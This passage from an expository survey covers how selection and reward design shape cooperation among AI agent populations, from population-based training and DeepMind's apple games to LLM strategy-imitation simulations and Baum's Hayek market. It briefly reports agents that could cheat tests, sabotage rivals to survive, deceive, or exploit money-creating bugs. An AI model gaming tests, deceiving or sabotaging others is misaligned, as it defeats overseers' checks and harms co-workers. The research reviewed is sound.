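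*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a practical response, which is to let an agent rewrite the software around it but keep the safeguards in parts it cannot change. These safeguards included limits on network access and a scan for attempts to cheat the tests. The paper also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

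## Population-based training with individual and shared motives

*Population-based training* trains many models in parallel and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. It usually copies single models, whereas AgentBreeder copied whole team designs. When the models also play with one another, the developer can score each one on its own reward or on its group's. This choice sets the level at which selection acts, and researchers at DeepMind have tried both.

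### Training a population

A developer who trains a neural network has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Poor settings can ruin a training run, and the best values often change as training goes on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, searched for good settings with populations of 10 to 80 models. One common version works as follows:

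1. Each model trains separately for a while, with its own weights and settings.
2. The program measures each model's fitness, for example its average reward in the last ten games.
3. If a model is in the bottom 20%, the program overwrites its weights and settings with those of a model picked at random from the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training continues.

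In population-based training, a copied agent starts with everything its parent has learned, unlike an animal's offspring. This is one reason the method can work within a single training run. Across 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the best agents trained this way averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best agents found by trying the same number of random settings.

The fitness score can differ from the signal that the models train on. Jaderberg and colleagues give an example with two models, whose fitness score is 1.2 minus the squares of two numbers that both start at 0.9. One model's training signal shrinks only the first number, and the other's shrinks only the second. When the models train separately, each one's score stops improving at about 0.4. If the weaker model copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its training signal, the pair reaches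 the maximum score. Selection can therefore move a population towards a goal that no member's training signal fully describes.

Selection in population-based training favours whatever scores best at the time. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this can lower performance later in training, because settings that bring quick gains may be worse in the long run.

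The models in these early experiments never interacted, so none could gain at a group's expense. Social dilemmas arise only when members of the population share something.

### Two games about apples

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, trained a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time to play one of two games on a grid. Agents earned one point for each apple they collected. In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field only if the water supply, some distance away, is clean enough. The water starts too dirty for any apples to grow, waste keeps building up, and agents earn nothing for leaving the field to clear it. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and stop growing back once an area is bare, so a group that picks as fast as it can soon has little left to pick.

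Both games last 1,000 steps. An agent can also fine another player, which costs the agent one point and the other player 50.

The agents changed at two speeds. Reinforcement learning quickly adjusted each agent's *policy network*, which chose its actions. Population-based training more slowly copied successful agents and altered their settings. In some versions of the experiment, those settings included a *reward network*, a very small neural network that gave the agent extra reward depending on how all five players were doing:

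total reward = own points + u(recent points of all five players)

If u rises when other players collect apples, cleaning the water becomes rewarding in itself. "Recent" apples are counted in a running total that fades by 2.5% a step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. This gives the agent some credit for apples that appear a while after it cleans. Only evolution, not reinforcement learning, could alter the reward network, by copying it and changing its weights at random.

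### Whose apples counted

Wang and colleagues varied which agents had reward networks and how the program chose the five players. The program either matched agents at random or ranked them by cooperativeness and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how long an agent had spent cleaning in its last game, and in Harvest, on how far its score had fallen below the group's average.

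The table gives the total score of all five players:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | Same as above | Same as above |
| One for each agent | Random | No better than 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| One for each agent | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players | Random | Very high | Very high |

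In Harvest, a group scores 400 if everyone picks as fast as possible. The two most successful versions matched agents that an earlier team had designed by hand to dislike unequal outcomes.

In the first four versions, an agent's own score determined whether the program copied it. This fails to sustain cooperation when agents are matched at random. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent loses 20 apples by cleaning but makes 50 more grow, which the five players share equally. Each player gets 10, so the group is 30 apples better off but the cleaner is 10 worse off, however many of the others also clean. Cleaners and non-cleaners meet much the same mix of partners, so non-cleaners score higher and the program copies them more often. A reward network that leads an agent to clean therefore tends to disappear from the population.

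When agents are matched by cooperativeness, however, a cleaner grouped with four other cleaners gains 50 apples and loses 20, so it ends up 30 ahead of an agent in a group where nobody cleans. This matching makes group members alike, as shared descent does in a family.

Sorting did not help agents without reward networks, however, probably because these agents kept learning. Cleaning brought an agent no immediate reward, and other players collected most of the resulting apples, so reinforcement learning would have worn down any inherited habit of cleaning. Selection can build up only traits that survive the learning between rounds of copying, and the reward network survived because learning could not change it.

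### One motive for five players

In the last version, the program kept a separate population of reward networks. For each game it drew one and gave it to all five players, whose policy networks still differed. It scored the reward network on the group's total points and each policy network on its own player's points. In the example above, a reward network that leads one player to clean now scores 30 more instead of 10 less. No player can have a more selfish reward network than the others in its game, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero for this part of the agent.

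Wang and colleagues took the idea from multilevel selection. They acknowledge that their method is not a standard case of it, because policy networks keep moving from one reward network to another. They also compare the reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well.

The experiment changed three things at once, so it is hard to tell what produced the cooperation. All five players had the same reward network, the group's total determined that network's fitness, and the network evolved separately from the policies. In the uniform robot teams of Waibel and colleagues, selection on individual scores worked as well as selection on team scores, so giving every player the same network may have mattered more than scoring the group. Wang and colleagues did not test separate reward networks for each player with fitness based on the group's total.

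In Cleanup, one of the evolved network's two internal units was almost unused. Wang and colleagues infer that agents needed only to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units mattered and had opposite effects, perhaps because agents also had to respond when others took too many apples.

Fines did not work as policing in Harvest. Agents with individual reward networks fined one another more often than agents with a shared network did. Each fine removed a total of 51 points, which lowered the group's score.

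Both successful versions relied on information that real systems may not have. Every agent with a reward network knew exactly what the other players had earned. Matching by cooperativeness also needed a reliable measure of cooperation, and the measure in Harvest could not distinguish an agent that held back from one that was bad at finding apples. Shared reward networks did worse and were less stable when Wang and colleagues based the extra reward on what other players expected to earn instead of what they had recently earned, though they still beat the basic method.

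### Selecting for team wins

A year earlier, another DeepMind team had used population-based training on agents that could succeed only with their teammates. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team of two tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

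Agents rewarded only for the result of a game learned nothing, because that signal was too rare. Each agent therefore had an internal reward that gave a value to each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or seeing a teammate capture it. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise this reward, while population-based training adjusted the values so that maximising the reward won games.

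Players of different ability shared teams, so the program had to work out how good each one was. It used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. It then calculated the chance that two copies of agent *i*, with rating ψᵢ, would beat two copies of agent *j*:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)/400))

With a lead of 100 points, this comes to 76%. If an agent did badly enough in such a comparison, the program replaced that agent's weights, internal reward and settings with those of the better agent, then changed some of the values.

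An agent could improve its chances of being copied only by helping its teams win. The game's normal points system gives six points to a player who captures the flag and five to the teammate, which creates a slight incentive to be the one who scores. Evolution could remove that difference because personal points did not count towards fitness. In Wang's basic version, by contrast, fitness under the same algorithm depended only on the apples an agent had collected for itself.

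The program still copied single agents, not teams, and teammates changed from game to game. In the mixed robot teams, selection on team scores worked poorly because it eliminated good robots that were in bad teams. The Capture the Flag agents probably avoided this problem because they played about 450,000 games with many different partners, so their ratings could separate skill from luck with teammates.

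Pairs of the trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of experienced human players. After practising against the agents for 12 hours, two professional games testers still won only 25% of games on new maps. The agents also played well with human teammates, although they had never played with humans in training.

This is good evidence that selection for team wins can produce coordination, but weak evidence about defection, because teammates always won or lost together and no agent could gain from its team's defeat.

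### Choosing partners instead of scoring groups

Selfish learners can also come to cooperate without any fitness score. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), 20 agents played the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got three points if both cooperated and one if both defected. If only one defected, it got four points and its partner got none. Every round, each agent picked a partner after seeing what all the others had done in their last game, and the partner could not refuse.

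The agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each learned only from its own points, and nothing copied successful agents. When the researchers paired them at random, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose, their behaviour went through four phases:

1. Agents had not yet learned to choose well, so a good record brought no benefit and nearly all of them defected.
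2. From about 2,500 training episodes, they picked partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents learned to defect against exploiters and cooperate with cooperators, and exploitation declined.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation. The commonest strategy was now *tit-for-tat*, which repeats whatever the partner last did.

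The payoffs explain the change. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, but an extra game of mutual cooperation is worth three points. An agent therefore scores higher by cooperating if doing so brings it, on average, more than a third of an extra game of mutual cooperation, but with random pairing it brings no extra games.

The result depended on how often agents tried random actions. Agents that experimented more moved through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end, while agents that experimented too little did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. A tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector by defecting had a bad record in the next round, so fewer agents chose it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most in the third phase, although they depended on others to limit defection.

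Partner choice suits markets better than teams with fixed members. The subagents in Moonshot's system, for example, cannot leave a bad partner or build a record that brings them more work.

### What language models have added

Little of the work since 2025 on populations of language-model agents tests cooperation when agents would gain by defecting. Much of it trains agents to win. For example, *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that training an agent against copies of itself raised its average win rate against four opponents by about 30%. *PopGen* (2026) uses a language model to write a varied population of partners and trains another agent to work with them. Its tests include collecting food that no agent can lift alone, which requires coordination but gives agents little reason to defect.

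The closest parallel to Wang's shared reward network evolves written rules without changing the models' weights. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), Kumar, Saito and colleagues gave six copies of one language model the same rules and had them gather materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could survive by sabotaging the others. A search program rewrote the rules over 30 rounds and kept those that gave the group the best combined score for productivity, survival and lack of conflict.

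Rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, a set written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.332, and the evolved rules scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6. Under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, 62% of agents' actions were social, mostly messages. The evolved rules cut this to 0.9% and told agents to deliver materials at once. The improvement did not come from preventing defection, since agents never attacked one another under either set of rules. The search never copied an agent for its own success, so no individual-level selection worked against the shared rules.

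A follow-up shows how strongly the fitness score affects the outcome. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, put three agents with cooperative rules and three with free-riding rules in the same game and let each side's rules evolve in turn. After 30 generations, both sides scored about 0.78 out of a maximum of 0.8. The researchers attribute this to the cooperators' punishment of free-riders. But the score rewarded use of the common pot and penalised free-riding within a side, so selection favoured contributing from the start.

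In another run, the researchers gave the free-riders hostile rules and scored them only on how badly the cooperators did. The cooperators' score then averaged about 0.2. Each result comes from a single run, although the near-equal ending also appeared when the researchers changed how much the pot grew.

Rivalry between groups can affect language models without any selection. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that combining repeated games with competition between groups maintained cooperation in two of three models. The researchers only prompted the models, so the models were reacting to the situation and had not evolved to cooperate.

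*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on social dilemmas with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions will affect its partner's learning. The trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with partners that always cooperated, but defected against partners that always defected. They also cooperated with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and avoided exploitation by agents trained only on their own rewards.

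Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained each agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward and changed only its partners. The agents were small networks that predict sequences, as language models do. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, half the time against another learning agent and half against a simple program with a random strategy. The learning agents came to cooperate. They defected if the researchers removed the random programs or told each agent what kind of partner it had.

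Weis and colleagues trace this to the need to work out a partner's strategy during the game. An agent that adapts to its partner is open to extortion, because the partner can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. Weis and colleagues expect language models to respond similarly because these models are trained on varied material and already adapt to what they read. The experiments, however, cover only small networks in a two-player game.

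## Language-model agents that copy the most successful strategies

Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned from their own rewards. People often learn by copying the strategies of those who earn more, which is called *payoff-biased imitation*, and users of AI assistants may do the same. This imitation spreads successful strategies without biological reproduction. Because each user compares individual payoffs, it is individual-level selection, and it could favour assistants that gain at everyone else's expense.

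Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this process with 512 users who each had an AI assistant. The simulation was meant to represent cases such as many assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its user best by sending as many requests as it can, but if they all do this, the service slows down for everyone. Something similar happened when AI companies' crawlers competed to download training data and knocked small code-hosting websites offline.

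### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies beforehand, because asking a model for a decision in every round would cost too much with hundreds of agents. They gave each model the rules of a game and told it to design either a Collective or a Selfish strategy. They used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, so that the results would not depend on one word. The model described its strategy in ordinary language and then turned the description into a short program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game.

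These programs react to what the other players do. A typical Collective program by Claude cooperates in the first round and continues to cooperate if at least half of the others did so in the previous round. If fewer than half did, it cooperates with a probability that falls as the number of cooperators falls. A typical Selfish program by GPT-5.4 Mini starts by defecting and cooperates only after at least two consecutive rounds in which at least half of the others cooperated.

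The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In every round, each player either cooperated or defected, then learned how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and splits them equally. With four players, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of two groups of four.
- In the collective-risk game, a defector keeps one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes.
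- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, much like the lake in GovSim. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone holds back, the stock recovers fully, but if everyone defects in the first round, it is gone for good.

### How users copied one another

In each generation, the simulation drew users at random into groups until everyone had played four games. The groups had 4 members in one set of runs and 64 in another. The researchers rescaled each user's total payoff so that 0 was the lowest a player could get and 1 the highest. Each user *i* then looked at one other user *j*, picked at random, and copied that user's setup with probability:

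P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs, and β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. With β at 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, a peer ahead by 0.1 about 52.5% of the time, and a peer ahead by the maximum of 1 about 73% of the time. Small differences therefore only slightly affect each choice, but the runs lasted 2,000 generations.

Users copied a peer's model and attitude but not the program itself, because people rarely see exactly what their assistant does. The copier drew a new program from the matching set. The model and the attitude each also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times and averaged the last 100 generations:

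| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare is the combined payoff of all players, scaled from the group's worst possible total (0%) to its best (100%). In the public goods game, each contribution adds one unit to the total, so welfare equals the share of choices that were cooperative. Players contributed 65% of the time in groups of 4 and 4% in groups of 64.

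In the collective-risk game, groups of 64 scored 23%, about the same as the 24% they would have scored if nobody had contributed. Universal defection scores above zero because the lowest total comes when a group falls one contributor short and the contributions are wasted. Groups of 4 scored 57%, well above the 14% that universal defection scores in a group of that size.

Collective users were nevertheless rare in the small collective-risk groups, because their assistants contributed too much. When the researchers tested the programs on every possible history of a short four-player game, Collective strategies contributed 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, although only half the group needed to contribute. If two of four players contribute, they receive two units each and the other two receive three each. Selfish users therefore earned more, and others copied them.

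The common-pool game shows that an assistant's instruction does not always predict its effect on the group. In small groups, welfare reached 91% even though 44% of users were Selfish. Nearly all of these users had Gemini, whose Selfish strategies managed the resource well in groups of 4. When the researchers raised β to 4, 87% of users ended up with Selfish Gemini strategies and welfare rose to 94%, so selection on individual payoffs produced almost the best possible result. In the public goods game, the same change cut welfare in small groups from 65% to 49%.

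### Why small groups kept some cooperation

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped cooperation survive in the small groups. If half the population is Collective, a random group of 4 is entirely Collective one time in 16. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion. Small groups therefore differ a good deal by luck, and those with many cooperators do better, which raises their members' chances of being copied. The variance between groups of 64 is a sixteenth of that between groups of 4, which makes the between-group term of the Price equation much smaller.

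In a single round of the public goods game, defectors earn more on average than cooperators if groups form at random, so luck alone would not sustain cooperation. Repeating the game changes this because the strategies react to one another.

Suppose for simplicity that Collective players contribute in the first round and continue only while everyone else does, and that Selfish players never contribute. In a group of 4, a user who switches from Collective to Selfish gains half a unit in the first round. But if all three partners are Collective, the switch ends their cooperation, and the user loses one unit in each of the other 19 rounds. When half the population is Collective, all three partners are Collective one time in eight, so the average loss over those rounds is 19/8, or about 2.4 units.

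In a group of 64, switching gains 0.97 units in the first round, and there is almost no chance that all 63 partners are Collective. Under these assumptions, Collective users earn more than Selfish ones once they make up about 30% of the population if groups have 4 members, but about 95% if groups have 64.

Larger groups also gave contributors a smaller return. Because the pot always doubled, a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64. The larger groups therefore faced a harsher dilemma, but they also varied less from one another, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

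Lucky draws for a few users do not seem to explain the result. The shares of Collective users hardly changed when the researchers increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out much of each user's luck. Users also did not copy whole groups. Groups broke up after each game, so a successful group influenced the next generation only through its members' individual payoffs.

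### Generosity that rose for one model

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied setups exactly, apart from random changes. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), a language model instead rewrote the strategies it inherited. Twelve copies of one model started with ten units each and played a donor game for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent gave away some of its units, and the other received twice that amount.

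No pair met twice, so an agent could not expect repayment from the partner it helped. It could gain only if other agents rewarded its generosity, a mechanism biologists call *indirect reciprocity*. Donors saw what share of its units the recipient had given in the previous round, what share that recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and modified them to make their own. The process ran for ten generations, five times for each model.

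Of the three models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had populations that grew richer on average as the process went on. Those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Wealth measures cooperation here because every donation doubles. Two of the five Claude runs failed. In those runs the first generation gave 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population that starts below some threshold ends up in mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists.

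In another version of the experiment, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's populations became somewhat richer, but Gemini's became much poorer because its agents punished in 14% of encounters, compared with less than 0.1% for Claude's.

Claude's populations became more generous without any competition between groups, which might suggest that individual-level selection can favour cooperation. Claude's best run offers some support for this: survivors were increasingly more generous than non-survivors in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run.

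But another possible explanation is the way each model rewrites strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The example of two groups of four assumed that every copy behaves like its parent. If copies differ from their parents in a consistent direction, average behaviour can change even when selection favours no agent.

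Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) address it in their own experiment by adding a condition without selection. The main results of Willis and colleagues do not have this weakness, because their random changes favoured neither attitude.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) makes two other objections to the donor game experiment. First, the experiment relied on a central record of what everyone had done. Second, the game had a fixed end, so purely self-interested players who reasoned backwards from the last round would never donate. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, which weakens the second objection. The record is a more serious problem, because agents that meet as strangers may have no reliable information about one another.

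### Newer models playing in pairs

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested newer models with a method that Willis and others had used in 2025 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes in response to three styles of prompt. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. In populations of 12 agents, attitudes that earned more tended to replace those that earned less, one agent at a time, until only one attitude remained.

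When aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperation was the most common outcome for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. When aggressive agents started with eight of the 12 places and the simulation flipped one action in ten at random, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance.

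Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results seem to conflict with those of Willis and colleagues but does not settle why. The number of players in each game seems a likely explanation. In a two-player game, an agent can respond to a defector without affecting anyone else, but in a group of 64 where agents see only totals, an agent that stops contributing hurts cooperators as much as defectors.

Models also differ greatly in how they respond to a partner. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. The figures for GPT-5 Mini were 10.5% and 2.8%. Results from one model may therefore not apply to another, even if both are recent.

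### Rules that make cooperation pay

Imitation need not favour defection if the rules of the game change. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this with six models and four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They told every model to maximise its own points. To study selection, they used *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of how the shares of different types change:

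rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses model *i*, fᵢ is that model's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A model with an above-average payoff becomes more common. Payoff-biased imitation roughly follows this equation in a very large population, where random fluctuations average out.

The researchers compared the original games with versions that had added rules. Their prisoner's dilemma pays each player two points if both cooperate and one if both defect, while a lone defector gets three and its partner none. The rules can make cooperation the better choice in the following ways:

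- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If both keep cooperating, each expects 10 points in total. A player who defects at once, and whose partner then defects for the rest of the game, expects only 7.
- Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay its partner two points, cooperating earns two points and defecting earns one, whatever the partner does.
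- A mediator acts for any player who delegates the decision to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that a player never loses by delegating.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see records of past behaviour.

The agents themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. The table shows average payoffs over all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates:

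| Rule | Six models in equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |

With no added rule, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, earned the least, and disappeared from the population. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection instead removed models that handled these rules badly. For example, GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have earned it more.

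An effective rule lets cooperators earn more than defectors in the same group. The within-group term of the Price equation then favours cooperation, so it can spread without competition between groups.

Reputation worked poorly, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that it too can sustain cooperation in theory. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. More detailed records did not help, whereas shortening the records in the donor game made Claude's populations less cooperative. The researchers could not run replicator dynamics on reputation because a player's result did not come from a fixed match-up of models, so it is unknown whether selection would have improved reputation's results.

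The near-perfect scores after selection also depend on favourable assumptions. The simulation enforced every contract automatically and at no cost. Selection could choose only among six existing models, so it could not produce a new agent better at exploiting the rules. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these rules, so a population in which every agent defects could stay that way. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use the same rules to collude against outsiders.

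### Programs that can read each other

Agents might also cooperate more if they could check one another's plans. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Neither player can then gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's program would defect too. Cooperation can therefore be stable even in a single round.

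Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that models can understand such code fairly well. The best model, o4-mini, was about 88% accurate at judging whether each of 239 programs would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperated.

The researchers then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play each other. One type of agent aimed only to maximise its payoff, another was also told not to deceive or exploit, and a third was told to use deception where it helped. Each agent wrote ten programs, one after another, and could read its opponent's previous program before writing the next. The researchers used the payoffs to model how the three types would spread under replicator dynamics.

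In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix of agents. In the other game, the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Agents that aimed only to maximise their payoff took over in this game from every starting mix.

Readable code therefore did not ensure cooperation. It may not even have been the main reason for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the programs relied on the opponent's code mostly at the start and later responded more to past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did well there because strategies like tit-for-tat, which do not require reading code, are simple and effective.

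### When one owner runs all the agents

The agents in these simulations pursue separate interests, and no owner cares about their total payoff. A company that runs 64 agents on one project does care about the total, and it has more control over the agents. It can let them communicate, record what each one does, give them different jobs and remove any that do harm. It can also copy the whole team's design when the team does well, which Willis and colleagues did not allow. Their agents were anonymous, could not communicate and did not need one another's work to complete a task, so the results for large groups may underestimate how much agents would cooperate in a well-managed system.

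In other ways, the simulations may be too optimistic. The users knew exactly what their peers had earned, and the rules of the game fixed how each action affected everyone. In a real team, an agent's score may be a poor measure of its contribution, because the agent could raise it by taking credit for a teammate's work or by leaving the hardest tasks to that teammate. The strategies in these games had neither option, since they could defect only in ways that the researchers had built in.

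The findings apply most directly to a system whose agents update their instructions or shared notes by copying whichever agent has the highest individual score. These updates can spread a greedy strategy even when all the agents are copies of one model. The owner could prevent this by ranking whole teams, or by keeping individual scores but penalizing agents for the harm they do to others, as the contracts in *CoopEval* can do.

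## Hayek: a learning program run as an internal market

Prices can also make an agent's individual score reflect how it affects others. In the 1990s, Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton built a learning program whose parts buy and sell the right to act. He called it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no central authority could collect.

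Hayek is made up of small computer programs that Baum calls agents, though they are far simpler than language-model agents. Each agent survives and reproduces according to the money it makes for itself, and Hayek never copies agents as a group. This is individual-level selection, which led the robots in mixed teams to neglect the large tokens that helped everyone. Baum designed the payments so that the same kind of selection would favour agents that help the whole system.

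### An auction for control

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a version that worked on puzzles. Its agents take turns as follows:

1. Each agent works out what it would do next and puts a value on the position it would reach. It bids that value, or all its wealth if it has less.
2. The highest bidder wins control of the whole puzzle. It pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction, or to the outside world if there was no previous winner.
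3. The winner makes its moves and collects any reward that the world pays for the result.
4. The agents bid again, and the next winner pays the current one. This continues until an agent declares the puzzle finished or the moves run out.

An agent profits if its reward plus the money it receives from selling exceeds what it paid. Any agent with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that starting sum, and takes about a tenth of the copy's later profits. Agents also pay a small tax on the computing they use. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the program deletes it and returns the remaining money to the agent that created it. The first agents consist of random code.

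### A chain of trades

Suppose the puzzle is to copy a stack of coloured blocks, and the world pays 10 for a correct copy. One agent clears away wrong blocks, a second stacks the right ones, and a third recognises that the copy is complete and ends the puzzle.

| Winner | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer | 2 to the world | 5 from the stacker | 3 |
| Stacker | 5 to the clearer | 9 from the closer | 4 |
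| Closer | 9 to the stacker | 10 from the world | 1 |

The profits add up to 8, which is the reward of 10 minus the 2 that the clearer paid to the world. Payments between agents cancel out, so the agents as a group can gain only from the world.

Suppose a fourth agent wins the second auction with a bid of 6 and puts the wrong blocks back. This returns the puzzle to its original state, for which the highest bid is 2, so the agent loses 4. The clearer still makes a profit because it sold its work before the damage. An agent that wins with a bid of 6 and does nothing loses 1, since the stacker will pay only 5, and both losing agents eventually go broke.

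An agent's profit therefore works much like a difference reward, but Hayek gets it from prices and does not have to rerun the team without that agent.

Baum and Durdanovic claim that if agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays, but this is not quite true while prices are low. An exact copy of the stacker could bid 6, sell to the closer for 9 and earn 3, although the world still pays 10. Its higher bid gives the clearer one more unit, and such competition raises prices until a newcomer has to do better work to profit. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, an earlier paper by Baum, states that a new agent can enter only if it has greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

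### When money or ownership fails

The argument requires that trades conserve money, so that whatever one agent pays, another receives. It also requires property rights, meaning that everything has an owner and no agent can take it without the owner's consent. In Hayek, the winner of an auction owns the whole puzzle. It can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

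If a programming error adds 3 units to the wealth of every auction winner, the idle agent that pays 6 and receives 5 now gains 2 each time, so it can multiply without helping. Baum and Durdanovic saw agents immediately exploit extra money and stop cooperating on the puzzles, both when new agents were given outside money and when bugs in the code created it. When taxes drained money too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

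Property rights failed in an earlier system by the computer scientist John Holland. In his *bucket brigade* of 1985, simple rules bid for the right to act, and winners paid their bids to the previous winners, as people in a line pass buckets of water. But many rules could be active at once, and they usually shared any reward. If five active rules share a reward of 10, each gets 2. If a sixth becomes active and its interference lowers the average total reward to 9, each gets 1.5. The sixth rule gains 1.5 while the system loses 1, so selection favours defection. Baum and Durdanovic report that systems of this type rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

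A later variant chose winners at random, giving higher bids a better chance. An agent that bid 1 against a rival's 9 could win one time in ten and take over a valuable position for very little. When Baum and Durdanovic put this rule into Hayek and changed nothing else, Hayek never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

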